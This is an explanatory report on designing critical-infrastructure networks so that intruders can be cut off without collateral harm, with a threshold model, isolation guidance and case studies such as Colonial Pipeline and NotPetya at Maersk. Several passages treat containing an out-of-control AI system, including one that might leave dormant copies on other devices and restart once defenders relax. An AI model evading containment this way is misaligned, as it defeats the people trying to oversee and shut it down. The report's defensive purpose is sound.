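# Engineering separability in advance so that threats can be removed without collateral harm

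## What separability means and why attackers hide among things defenders protect

Separability means that defenders can remove a hostile or compromised part of a system while the services they want to protect keep running. It matters most in computing, where intruders often work from inside other people's machines. Ransomware gangs, state-backed hackers and, in a case researchers have begun to plan for, an AI system that nobody controls may all operate on networks, computers, accounts and chips that other people need. Defenders can often stop them by shutting something down, but that may also cut off services that other people depend on.

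A system is separable when the defender can single out the threat and act on it alone, and the protected service can run without whatever the defender cuts off. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a water company finds an intruder on one office laptop and can disconnect that laptop in a minute. If the laptop also holds the only copy of the program that sets the chlorine dose, disconnecting it would disrupt water treatment. Or suppose the company can run its pumps for a month with every outside line unplugged, but the intruder is on the pump controllers themselves. Unplugging the lines wouldn't harm the service, but it wouldn't remove the intruder either.

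When either condition fails, the threat and the service are entangled. They share infrastructure, access or some function, so acting on one harms the other. Collateral harm is damage to people, services or systems other than the target of the removal.

### The vocabulary

The water company's pumps, valves and dosing equipment are controlled by operational technology (OT), meaning computers that run physical processes, unlike the office computers that handle email and bills. A few of these machines are vital systems, which means they belong to the smallest set needed to deliver the critical service, in this case clean tap water. The company probably also rents computing from a cloud provider, where it is a tenant, one of many customers on shared machines. Each program it runs there is a workload, including any AI agent that answers customers' complaints.

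People and programs access computer systems with credentials such as passwords, keys, tokens or certificates. If forty engineers share one password and an intruder steals it, the company can lock out the intruder only by locking out all forty engineers too. The engineers are in the password's blast radius, which is the set of users and services disrupted when a component fails or is shut off.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, cyber-security guidance written with foreign partners for operators of critical infrastructure, distinguishes separation from isolation. Separation means having independent infrastructure. A separate operational technology (OT) network shares no switch, router or computer with any other network, and nobody can control its backup generators from the less critical side. Isolation is the ability to disconnect on demand and keep running, and an isolation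 point is the place built in advance for disconnecting. The guidance treats physical separation as a prerequisite for physical isolation. If pumps depend on the office network for their logins or clock, for example, disconnecting that network may stop them. Isolation also breaks the automatic exchange of data between systems, so staff need a manual fallback that uses people and local controls to deliver the service, usually at a reduced level.

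Cloud computing makes it especially hard to single out a threat. In the opinion piece *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I engage?"), Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, imagines a brigade in the far north of Scandinavia that has traced a digital service supporting the enemy's command. The service runs in a commercial cloud, where its computations can move between physical servers and the same infrastructure carries civilian services. The staff cannot say whether the target is one server, several, or the whole data centre, so they have identified nothing they can strike on its own.

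### How entanglement protects an attacker

A simple decision rule shows the mechanism. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what a real decision involves. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm that removing it would prevent, and C the collateral harm of the removal. Bystanders lose their service whether or not the alarm was true, so the defender who cuts pays C for certain. The gain comes only if the threat is real, which makes the expected gain pH. Cutting pays when

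pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

The threshold for action is therefore p = C/H. If H is 100 and removing the threat does collateral harm of 40, the defender should wait until the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If earlier engineering has reduced the collateral harm to 4, the threshold falls to 4%. The defender can then act earlier and on much weaker evidence, perhaps a few odd log entries, instead of waiting for a nearly finished investigation.

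An attacker can hide by leaving few traces, which keeps p low, or by settling among things the defender is unwilling to switch off, which raises C. The second method can work even on a defender who knows exactly where the attacker is, because once C reaches H, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of evidence justifies the cut.

An out-of-control AI system could have the second kind of cover without seeking it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what such a system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, production facilities and robots. People depend on most of these too. His most severe class of response, shutting down power and production, would mean accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He expects leaders to authorise drastic shutdowns more readily if they know beforehand that the harm will be manageable,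 which is the threshold rule in words. He also suggests that credible containment would make an AI system's plans less certain and so deter it from attempting a takeover. Both claims concern events that have not happened, and the second needs more assumptions because it supposes a system that weighs its chances and can see the preparations.

One of the rule's two large assumptions is that the cut works, but it may fail. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the defenders relax, and a human intruder may have a second stolen password. If the cut succeeds only with probability e, the expected gain falls to peH and the threshold rises to C/(eH).

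| Chance that the cut works | Threshold when C = 40 | Threshold when C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | cutting never pays | 0.16 |

An unreliable cut can therefore still be worth making if it causes little collateral harm, but not if it causes a lot. Delay has a similar effect. If half the damage happens while the defender gathers evidence, the harm left to prevent is 50, and the thresholds double to 0.80 and 0.08 even for a cut that always works. A defender whose cut causes a lot of collateral harm may find that, by the time it has the evidence it was waiting for, it needs stronger evidence to justify the cut.

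The rule also assumes that a single scale can measure both harms. Often no such scale exists. A stolen customer database and a night without power on a dialysis ward, for example, have no common unit, so the exact threshold is a matter of judgement. But however the defender weighs the two harms, a tenfold fall in collateral harm lowers the threshold tenfold.

### The older legal form of the idea

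All of this assumes a defender who cares about C, and not everyone does. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports Iran's justification, that the US military used AI systems hosted on Amazon's cloud for intelligence analysis and war simulations. It also lists customers that lost service, including three large Emirati banks, two payment firms, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing platform Careem. Many of the businesses exposed had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their workloads ran there. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once, which defeated the usual backup arrangements.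 US and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March, according to Lawfare. The banks' presence did not shield any military work the Amazon sites may have hosted, and the entanglement exposed the banks to the strikes.

The law of war has dealt with this danger for decades. Article 58 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I and in force since December 1978, covers the side that may be attacked. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) explains that warring parties must move civilians and civilian property away from military objectives as far as feasible. They must also avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. An army that puts its headquarters beside a hospital has neglected this duty, whatever its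 enemy then does. Lawyers have written far more about the attacker's obligations, which include a comparison much like the one between pH and C. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Article 58 is harder to apply to digital infrastructure because a bank and an army can share a building, a server or a login system without either having chosen to share with the other. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care*, hold that the designers of digital infrastructure must consider the article, which would extend the duty from where barracks are built to how networks are designed. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that a data centre serving both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction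 offers a definite military advantage. On its reading, backups do not affect the assessment of that advantage, so a company cannot restore a shared site's protection by keeping a copy elsewhere, though the copy may keep its customers served.

*Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asks governments to find legal and practical measures such as "physically or technically separating" military infrastructure, services and products from civilian ones, so far as feasible. According to The Record, the ICRC gives technology companies the same advice about the data and communications infrastructure they provide. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, treats this as peacetime work in the post *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*. Klonowska and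 Schmitt (2026) likewise argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how well to protect them may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts.

There is no agreed standard for how far states must go. The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in New York in July, still asks them to build a shared understanding of the risks and identify practical measures. Computer Weekly's *Can data sovereignty become a liability in war?* doubts that the separation can last, because civilian systems support logistics and communications that armies also use. That doubt is fair for whole data centres and networks, but weaker for particular services, which the ICRC's wording also allows states to separate. The separation also has to match the kind of removal that somebody may attempt, and a partition in software helps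 only when the removal is done through software. It may let a provider close one military customer's account and leave the rest alone, but a drone that hits the building destroys both sides of the partition.

The legal case also differs from a network intrusion in who can separate the target from the civilian systems around it. An army can move its own workloads off a civilian cloud, but a hacker who benefits from hiding among a hospital's systems will not leave on request, so the hospital and its suppliers have to arrange their systems in advance to be able to cut the hacker off.

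### Whether cheap cuts invite careless ones

If collateral harm restrains defenders, lowering it weakens that restraint. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to authorise a shutdown more readily when the harm is manageable. This would help against a real threat, but it would also make shutdowns over false alarms more likely.

The threshold rule partly supports this worry. In borderline cases, where the evidence only just meets the threshold, a defender using a threshold of 0.04 makes 25 cuts for each real threat it removes. The other 24 are false alarms, and at 4 units of harm each, they do 96 units of harm to bystanders. At the old threshold of 0.40, the defender makes five cuts for every two real threats. That is 1.5 false alarms per threat at 40 units each, or 60 units of harm. Defenders who make every low-harm cut the threshold allows can therefore do more total harm to bystanders, although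 each cut does less.

Reducing collateral harm is still worthwhile, because the defender could keep its old threshold and do a tenth as much harm each time it acts. It acts below that threshold only when it expects to prevent more harm than it causes. But it can cause more harm than it prevents if it misjudges C, most likely by leaving out harm to other people. Suppose an official counts 4 units of harm when the true figure is 20. The right threshold is 0.20, but the official acts at 0.10, causing 20 units of harm to prevent an expected 10.

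Seizures of internet domains have taken down bystanders' sites. The bluntest proposal is to shut down the internet worldwide to stop a rogue AI, and most of the harm would fall on people with no say in the decision. Governments at war are also tempted to shut down their own or their enemy's networks. In a 2023 report excerpted in de Kerviler's *Protection of civilians against digital threats*, an ICRC advisory board urged belligerents not to cut off civilians' internet access. Civilians use it to find safety and reach their families, and the board thought a shutdown intended to stop disinformation could make the disinformation worse.

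The practical response is to set the conditions for isolating systems before anyone is under pressure to isolate them. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to define trigger criteria in advance for each step of a graduated plan. In its example of an electricity company, the first step removes only remote workers' access to operational technology (OT), and the last isolates the vital systems completely. The guidance warns that isolation interrupts links with other utilities and that operators must plan to work in that state for an extended period. Gruetzemacher would add a quick reset, modeled on stock exchange trading halts, at least for accidents without an intelligent adversary. A quick reset would reduce the harm from a mistaken disconnection by shortening it.

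Written triggers can be set too low, and officials can ignore them. Leaving C high is still a poor substitute, because it mainly restrains defenders who care about bystanders. It does little to stop a reckless defender, who would act anyway and do ten times the damage.

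## Finding out what must keep running and what it depends on

To cut off an intruder without stopping a service, defenders need to know which machines the service runs on. Someone has to name the critical service, decide how much of it must continue, list the vital systems that deliver that much, and then, hardest of all, trace what those systems rely on.

Much of the official advice on this work comes from CI Fortify, a programme that the Australian Signals Directorate started in October 2025. The agency asked operators of critical infrastructure to be able to run their vital systems for three months without any connection to the internet or other networks, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a version modelled on the Australian one in May 2026, with a looser target of "weeks to months", Cybersecurity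 Dive reported. On 28 July, CISA (2026), the FBI and international partners joined the Directorate in publishing its *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*, which gives detailed steps.

In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison of the Directorate said the target is three months because a company can lose its billing system for a week or two without much damage, but three months would hurt. The longer period pushes managers to work out what they would do without the system. CISA advises operators to assume that in a conflict, phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the operational technology (OT).

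The guidance is not binding. The Directorate is not a regulator, and Hutchison said Australia's Home Affairs department would have to decide whether to make any of the guidance mandatory. CISA began its first assessments of American operators in May as a pilot. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, an official said in September that the agency and its partners were still assessing whether organisations could isolate and recover. CISA's regional offices, which have a key role in the assessments, have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, so the results may take a while.

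### Deciding how much must keep running

Step 1 of the joint advice is to identify the vital systems. Step 2 is to identify critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and set a delivery target based on their needs, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. CISA's guidance in May started with the customers. That order is easier to follow because nobody can pick the smallest set of systems without knowing how much it has to deliver.

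Suppose a water company has eight pumps that each deliver 5 million litres a day. If its district could manage on 15 million litres a day, only three pumps and whatever runs them are vital. That minimum has to cover the whole district. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that water systems aren't designed to supply one customer over another, as an energy utility can.

Hutchison expects companies to struggle to tell vital systems from those that only feel vital. Her test for a water company is whether the water still flows without a given system. By that test, billing is not vital, even if the finance department objects, but some machines on the office network may be.

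The list also depends on how long the isolation lasts. A program that orders chlorine isn't vital over a weekend if the tank is full, but over three months the company needs either the program or someone to order by phone from a supplier that accepts phone orders.

In step 3, the operator groups its machines by how critical and how exposed to attack they are, so that each group can later have its own boundary.

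### Mapping the connections

Step 4 is to record every point where a vital network connects to anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate lists office systems, vendors' remote access (including access kept for emergencies), the internet, cloud services and the networks of other utilities. Operators should also note where their traffic crosses equipment they don't own, such as a phone company's lines or a satellite link. When Telstra's network failed across Australia on 8 July 2026, the outage interrupted card payments and regional trains in Victoria as well as phone calls.

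For each connection, the operator writes down who owns the systems at both ends, what information passes between them, and how long the service can run without the connection. The record also includes firewall and router settings and emergency contacts. Staff have to update the record whenever they change the equipment.

Recording what passes through each connection helps show which systems depend on each other. An intruder can use any connection as a route, but one system depends on another only if it stops working without it. Cutting a cable that carries monthly reports to the accounts office does the pumps no harm if the cable carries nothing else, but it may also carry something the pumps need that nobody wrote down.

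### Dependencies that are easy to miss

Many of these dependencies are background services that people notice only when they fail. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, often checks passwords for the plant as well as the office. If it runs in the office, disconnecting the office network from the plant may leave plant operators unable to log in to their screens. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a machine's name into its numerical address. If a control server looks up its pump station by name and the disconnection cuts it off from DNS, it may fail to find the station even though the cable between server and station is intact.

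Losing a time source can take weeks to cause a failure. If a plant computer sets its clock from the office network and that clock loses five seconds a day on its own, it will be five minutes slow after 60 days of isolation. Kerberos, the login protocol that Active Directory uses, by default rejects requests when two clocks differ by more than five minutes. Logins could therefore start failing two-thirds of the way through a three-month isolation.

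One physical machine can run several virtual machines, which are programs that each behave like a separate computer. The control server and the email server may therefore appear as two boxes on the network diagram but run on the same machine or keep their files on the same disks, in which case there is no cable to cut that would separate them.

Some dependencies matter only when something breaks during the isolation. The plant's backups, or the only current copies of its settings, may be stored in an office document system. Restored software may not start until it contacts a licensing server, a dependency that POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* describes as underappreciated. The same article also names cloud-connected control systems and protective relays that a vendor manages remotely. Vendors who can still travel to the site may be unavailable, because in a crisis every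 operator will want the same contractors. Operators will also compete for fuel and chemicals.

AI services that run on another company's computers belong with the cloud services in step 4. Suppose a hosted model reads the sensors at a water treatment works and calculates the chlorine dose. The calculation stops if the works' outside connection is cut, or if the model is shut off because it has started to misbehave. The provider may not allow a copy on site, so somebody at the works has to be able to calculate the dose.

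### A worked example

An invented water company with eight systems shows how to use such a map. The example leaves out electricity, staff and chemicals, which a real map has to include. The historian is a database of flow and pressure readings, and the vendor gateway lets the pump manufacturer log in from outside.

| System | Needs, according to the inventory | Has links to |
|---|---|---|
| Pump controllers | Control server | Control server, vendor gateway |
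| Control server | Tank sensors, plant storage | Pump controllers, tank sensors, plant storage, historian |
| Tank sensors | Nothing | Control server |
| Plant storage | Nothing | Control server |
| Historian | Control server, login server | Control server, login server, office server |
| Vendor gateway | Login server | Pump controllers, login server, office server |
| Login server | Nothing | Historian, vendor gateway, office server |
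| Office server (email and bills) | Login server, historian | Historian, vendor gateway, login server |

The middle column is a dependency graph, where each entry is an arrow from a system to something it needs. To find everything that pumping depends on, we follow the arrows from the pump controllers. They lead to the control server, a direct dependency, and from there to the tank sensors and the plant storage, both indirect dependencies. The sensors and storage need nothing else, so the search ends with four vital systems, including the pump controllers.

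The right-hand column lists ten links. To separate pumping from the office network, the company has to remove enough of them that no route runs from a vital system to the login server or the office server. Disconnecting the historian and the vendor gateway from both of those servers would take four cuts. The company could achieve the same separation with two cuts, one between the control server and the historian and one between the pump controllers and the vendor gateway.

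Cutting one link is not enough, because two routes to the office share no link. One runs from the control server through the historian to the office server, and the other from the pump controllers through the vendor gateway. This kind of check always works because, by Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of links that must be cut to separate two groups of machines equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. Software can therefore find the smallest set of links to cut in a network with thousands of machines.

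Counting links isn't enough to choose where to cut, though, because the cut must also leave all the vital systems on the same side. The company therefore has to list those systems first. For example, disconnecting the pump controllers from the control server and the vendor gateway also means cutting only two links, and it separates the controllers from the office just as well, but the pumps then receive no instructions.

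Now suppose the inventory omits a dependency. The pump controllers obey only commands that come with a valid certificate, a signed file that identifies the sender. The control server's certificate lasts 30 days, and years ago an engineer set up the server to fetch each new one from the office login server through the historian. The inventory lists only flow reports for the historian link.

Ten days after the certificate was last renewed, the company finds an intruder in the office and makes its two cuts. The pumps run normally for another 20 days. Then the certificate expires and the controllers reject every command. The pumps stop because the manufacturer designed them to stop when they lose contact with the control server. A weekend drill would not have revealed the problem.

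With the missing arrows added, pumping also depends on the historian and the login server, so six systems are vital instead of four. Only the office server still has to be separated from them, and the smallest cut that does this rises to three links. That cut would keep the pumps running but leave the login server connected to them. The intruder may already control that server, because every office account goes through it. It would be better to give the plant its own certificate server, so that the original two cuts work.

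Following the arrows backwards from a system shows its blast radius, meaning everything that fails if it is switched off. According to the inventory, switching off the login server would take down the historian, the vendor gateway and the office server. The control server and the pump controllers would eventually fail too, making five systems in all. A manager relying on the inventory could switch off the login server to remove the intruder and believe that the water supply was safe.

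### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day over 5,500 miles, roughly 45% of the fuel the US East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021 the company found that criminals had encrypted its business computers, and the control room halted the whole pipeline. It restarted the following Wednesday afternoon, by which time it would normally have moved about half a billion gallons. A senator said at a hearing a month later that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

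Joseph Blount, the chief executive, testified that investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the operational technology (OT), but nobody knew that on the first day. He said shutting down was worthwhile if there was a "one percent chance" that they had. Under the threshold rule p > C/H, acting at 1% makes sense only if a compromised pipeline would do more than a hundred times as much harm as a halted one.

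The Australian Signals Directorate cites the Colonial Pipeline case as an example of how business and operational systems depend on each other. The restart fits that description better than the halt, which Colonial made because it was unsure where the attackers were. Blount said Colonial had to restore critical business systems before it could restart safely. At least some of the pipeline's vital systems were therefore among those attacked. Staff ran small sections by hand, but the operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole line that way.

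Colonial's map also left out an old remote-access profile that the attackers probably used to get in. The company did not mean to have the profile in use. Blount said that Colonial could not see it and that penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed it.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

On 2 September 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced a cyberattack. Its first response was "to shut down all global systems", according to its quarterly results, quoted in an evidence review by BlastWave, which sells industrial network security. British production stopped for about five weeks and resumed in phases from 8 October. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reported that the UK plants normally build around 1,000 cars a day.

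JLR reported £196 million in cyber-related costs for the quarter. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit group of industry experts, estimated that the British economy lost £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Most of this was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). Suppliers lost business because JLR had stopped production, and a map of JLR's own computers would not have included them. CISA officials now urge operators to trace who depends on them as well as whom they depend on.

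Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* states that JLR "had no way to isolate plants or functions". The public record confirms the global shutdown but not this claim, though it may be true. BlastWave found no public evidence that the attackers reached the plants' control systems, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre thought the October restart made serious damage to those systems unlikely. The factories therefore probably stopped because they needed business systems that JLR had switched off. This doesn't show whether JLR could have isolated a plant and kept it building cars, and the Centre remarked that unusually few technical details had emerged.

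JLR might also have had a way to isolate its plants but not trusted it. BlastWave summarises a New York Times investigation that found the intruders were inside by June, when JLR was already rebuilding an old server that production relied on. If that is right, the company knew of at least one critical dependency, and by September it had good reason to doubt that any internal boundary was secure.

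JLR also doubted its own staff accounts. Ashish Shrestha, then its head of information security, wanted to be sure that Microsoft 365 was safe, because the company needed it to communicate during the response. He found no sign that the attackers had compromised the login system, but he still called in 30,000 people to reset their passwords in person, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reported, because an attacker who held an account could have reset its password remotely.

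## Building networks that can be cut in chosen places

A map like the water company's shows which links to cut, but the company still has to install something at each of those links that can cut it. Until it does, its network may be flat, meaning any machine can open a connection to any other. An intruder who gets into one office laptop can then try every pump controller. Security specialists call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes flat networks as common in small and medium-sized businesses, where an intruder with a stolen login can reach most systems.

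Segmentation divides a network into groups of machines and sends all traffic between the groups through a few devices that can block it. These devices filter traffic every day, and in an emergency staff can use them to cut off a group. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolation points inside critical networks as well as around them, because they can confine an attack to part of a plant and help staff remove the attacker faster.

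### Counting which machines can reach which

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines on a flat network. Each can open a connection to 999 others, which makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible connections, counting A to B and B to A separately. If the company splits the machines into 20 segments of 50 and blocks all traffic between them, 20 × 50 × 49 = 49,000 possible connections remain, and an intruder on any one machine can try to reach 49 others.

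Segmentation also reduces the collateral harm of acting on a suspicion. Disconnecting one segment takes 50 machines out of service instead of 1,000. If all the machines matter equally, the collateral harm C and the threshold C/H both fall to a twentieth of what they were.

*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) defines segmentedness as the share of pairs that the network's rules forbid. A flat network scores 0 and the company's new one scores 1 − 49,000/999,000, or about 0.95. The number of segments is a poorer measure because it ignores their sizes. If one segment held 525 machines and the other 19 held 25 each, the rules would still allow 286,500 pairs, nearly six times as many as with equal segments.

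Then the company adds a management server that installs updates everywhere, so it can exchange traffic with every segment. This adds only 2,000 ordered pairs, but any machine can now reach any other in two steps through the server.

| Network | Pairs within one step | Pairs within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% |
| 20 equal segments | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20 equal segments and a management server | 5.1% | 100% |

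The segmentedness score hardly changes, and Dube acknowledges that it ignores movement through intermediate machines. He shows that testing 97 random pairs is enough to estimate the score to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, however large the network is. (In the worst case, when half the pairs are open, the calculation is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96.04, rounded up to 97.) But the server belongs to only 1,000 of the 500,500 possible pairs, counting each pair once, so an audit of 97 random pairs has an 82% chance of missing it.

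The company could set its firewalls to let the server open connections to other machines but block them from connecting to it. An intruder could then no longer take the easy first step of connecting to the server from an infected machine, but could still steal the login when the server or an administrator logs in to that machine.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

Something similar happened at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. In June 2017 attackers spread the NotPetya malware through a backdoor in the automatic updates of MeDoc, a program for filing Ukrainian tax returns. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) reports the account of Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief. The day before the attack, a domain administrator, whose login worked across the company, had logged in to Maersk's MeDoc server to take an inventory. Windows can keep a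 hash, a scrambled form of a password that other machines accept as proof of identity, and NotPetya stole the administrator's hash.

NotPetya infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers at Maersk within seven minutes and stopped when it had almost nothing left to infect. Maersk had patched the Windows flaw that the malware tried first, but NotPetya could also spread using a stolen login, and any internal boundaries in the network did not block that login. Seven minutes is too short for managers to meet and agree on what to disconnect, so only barriers that were already working could have helped.

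NotPetya destroyed 49,000 of Maersk's laptops and about 3,500 of its servers. It also damaged Active Directory and the software that controlled the company's virtual machines. Maersk's chairman said staff then installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That article put the cost at $250 million or more, and Banks later put the lost revenue at $350 million.

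Banks, a Maersk executive, guessed that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of the company's machines, less than 1% of the actual number, if nobody there had held permanent administrator rights. He credited this reduction to control over logins, but a firewall that blocked administrative connections out of the MeDoc server's segment might have achieved much the same, because an intruder can't use a valid login on a machine they can't reach.

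Maersk later began disconnecting suspicious machines automatically and talking to their owners afterwards. In November 2018, by Banks's account, a NotPetya variant called Bad Rabbit infected one employee's computer in Russia and no others. Banks found this encouraging but noted that the attack wasn't identical to NotPetya.

### Barriers from strongest to weakest

The Australian Signals Directorate ranks physical isolation highest and calls settings-based barriers "minimally effective". The methods in between are ranked less strictly because they serve different purposes.

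With physical separation, nothing joins the office network to the vital systems, so traffic cannot cross even if a setting is wrong. The two networks may still use the same cable if each has its own fibres or its own wavelength of light, although a digger that cuts the cable would disconnect both. The company has to pay for a second set of equipment, give up convenient data exchange, and build local versions of the background services that the plant used to share with the office.

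Malware can still reach an isolated plant on the USB sticks that staff use to carry files in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the machines that scan those sticks may not be getting updates. The plant's other software also falls behind on security patches, and outside specialists can see less of what is happening there.

Where traffic has to cross somebody else's network, such as a phone company's, an encrypted tunnel is the next best choice. A device at each end encrypts the traffic and discards anything that didn't come through the tunnel. Someone inside the phone company's network then can't read the pump commands, alter them undetected or add new ones. But malware can still pass through the tunnel from one end to the other, and the tunnel fails when the phone line fails. The operator also has to manage the keys and keep the encryption devices patched. The Australian Signals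 Directorate advises operators to use dedicated devices instead of the encryption built into plant equipment, and to configure them only from the protected side.

A data diode is hardware that lets data through in one direction only, for example a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points out of the plant, the office can receive flow readings but can't send anything back, whatever passwords an intruder has stolen. It can also carry reports while the plant is otherwise isolated. However, most network software relies on replies. Two computers usually begin with a handshake, in which each confirms that it can receive data from the other, and a diode blocks one direction of this exchange. Operators therefore need special software on both sides and, in the Directorate's view, expert advice.

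A diode can also expose a hidden dependency early. One on the water company's historian link would have blocked the control server's next certificate renewal. The pumps would still have stopped, but probably on an ordinary working day, when staff could reconnect the link and fix the problem.

Firewalls allow two-way traffic and check each connection against rules about what may connect to what, and for what purpose. Microsegmentation applies such rules to much smaller groups of machines, down to single ones. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) applies them to individual programs, using rules that run inside programmable switches. With finer rules, an intruder has fewer machines to try, and defenders can disconnect a smaller part of the network at a time. But finer rules take more work to write and update, and any connection they allow is still open to an intruder.

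Virtual local area networks (VLANs) are the weakest of these barriers and one of the cheapest, because almost every existing switch supports them. The switch labels each piece of traffic with a group number and delivers it only within that group, so one switch works like several separate ones. This keeps ordinary traffic apart and can slow malware that has no control over the switch. But the separation is only a setting, which an intruder could change deliberately or a technician could change by mistake.

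The Australian Signals Directorate accepts using VLANs to separate vital systems from others only as an interim step toward physical or encrypted isolation. In the meantime, it tells operators to set up the VLANs by hand on each switch that needs them. Some switches can copy VLAN settings to one another automatically, which would also spread any mistake.

The advice is similarly cautious about systems that turn one central policy into settings for hundreds of devices, because an attacker may exploit differences between the policy and what the devices do. Microsegmentation that relies on such a system has the same weakness, however fine-grained its rules are.

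### Why the switches need a network of their own

If switches and firewalls accept administrators' instructions over the office network, an intruder there with an administrator's password can reopen a link that the company has just closed. This is the same problem as with the management server, but here the machines the intruder can reach are the switches and firewalls themselves.

The Australian Signals Directorate wants a physically separate management network wherever possible. Each switch or firewall connects to it through a port that carries no other traffic, and administrators work from computers reserved for that purpose. Nobody should be able to log in remotely from a less trusted network. If the management network has to cross a phone company's lines, it needs its own encryption.

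A separate management network also keeps defenders in control while they isolate part of the network. If the commands that close a link travel over that link, closing it may lock out the engineers who need to close other links, or to reopen this one because the cut stopped the pumps.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is expanding its guidance on this subject. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released on 21 September, would replace the 2023 edition. It adds advice on protecting system management functions and on applying zero trust, an approach that assumes intruders may already be inside and checks each user, device and connection, even those on the internal network. The draft also extends the introduction to more kinds of operator, including water utilities, freight railways and ships. NIST is taking comments until 30 November.

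Zero trust is harder to apply to pumps than to laptops. In their April guide to the subject, CISA and other US agencies list old equipment, operating constraints and safety requirements as difficulties. The National Security Agency also described old equipment as a difficulty in its guidance of 8 October, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. A controller that cannot check who is sending it commands needs another device in front of it to do so.

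### Paths that have to stay open

Even a well-built barrier needs a few openings. Somebody has to program the pump controllers, usually from an engineering workstation, so the firewall must let that workstation through. At the water company, an intruder who takes over the workstation can use the same opening to change the chlorine dose, just as an engineer can. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026), an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that a firewall can correctly pass an authorised connection without establishing whether the requested change is legitimate.

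The piece cites a US advisory from April, updated in July, on Iranian-affiliated attackers who tampered with controllers' project files and with what operators saw on their screens. The attacks disrupted operations and cost money, but the advisory reported no catastrophic physical failure. The attackers targeted internet-accessible controllers, so the case shows what an attacker can do after reaching a controller, whether by a permitted path or not.

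Operators can narrow the permitted path. The April guide recommends that remote engineers go through a jump host, 24x7 Magazine reported. This closely monitored computer sits in a buffer zone between the office and the plant, and engineers must log in to it before going further. The guide also cautions against connecting the office's login system directly to the plant's. With separate systems, a stolen office password doesn't automatically work on the pumps.

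The path can also stay closed most of the time. If engineers need the workstation for four hours a month, the company can leave it unplugged otherwise, so the path is open about 0.5% of the time. This stops an intruder who needs access at a moment of his own choosing, such as the first day of a war, but not malware that waits on the workstation for the next maintenance session. To detect changes made by such malware, the company can keep a protected copy of each controller's program and compare it with the program on the controller after every session.

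Eurasia Review also recommends separating permission to monitor a system from permission to change it. An AI system that summarises maintenance records only needs to read them. An AI agent that can change controller settings is as powerful as the engineering workstation, and the article argues that independent equipment must be able to block any action the agent is not authorised to take.

Closing the remote path to a controller must not stop the machinery it runs. Security engineers often design a gateway to "fail closed", so that it blocks everything when it breaks. That makes sense for remote programming, but a furnace or pump may need to keep regulating itself while technicians repair the gateway. The operator should then withdraw permission to edit the controller but leave the local control loop and safety systems running.

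### Sites too far apart to separate physically

Physical separation is easiest at a single fenced plant. A water company with 40 pumping stations across a region may not own any of the cables between them. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for such operators. It tells them to treat every phone company's network as potentially hostile and send their traffic through encrypted tunnels.

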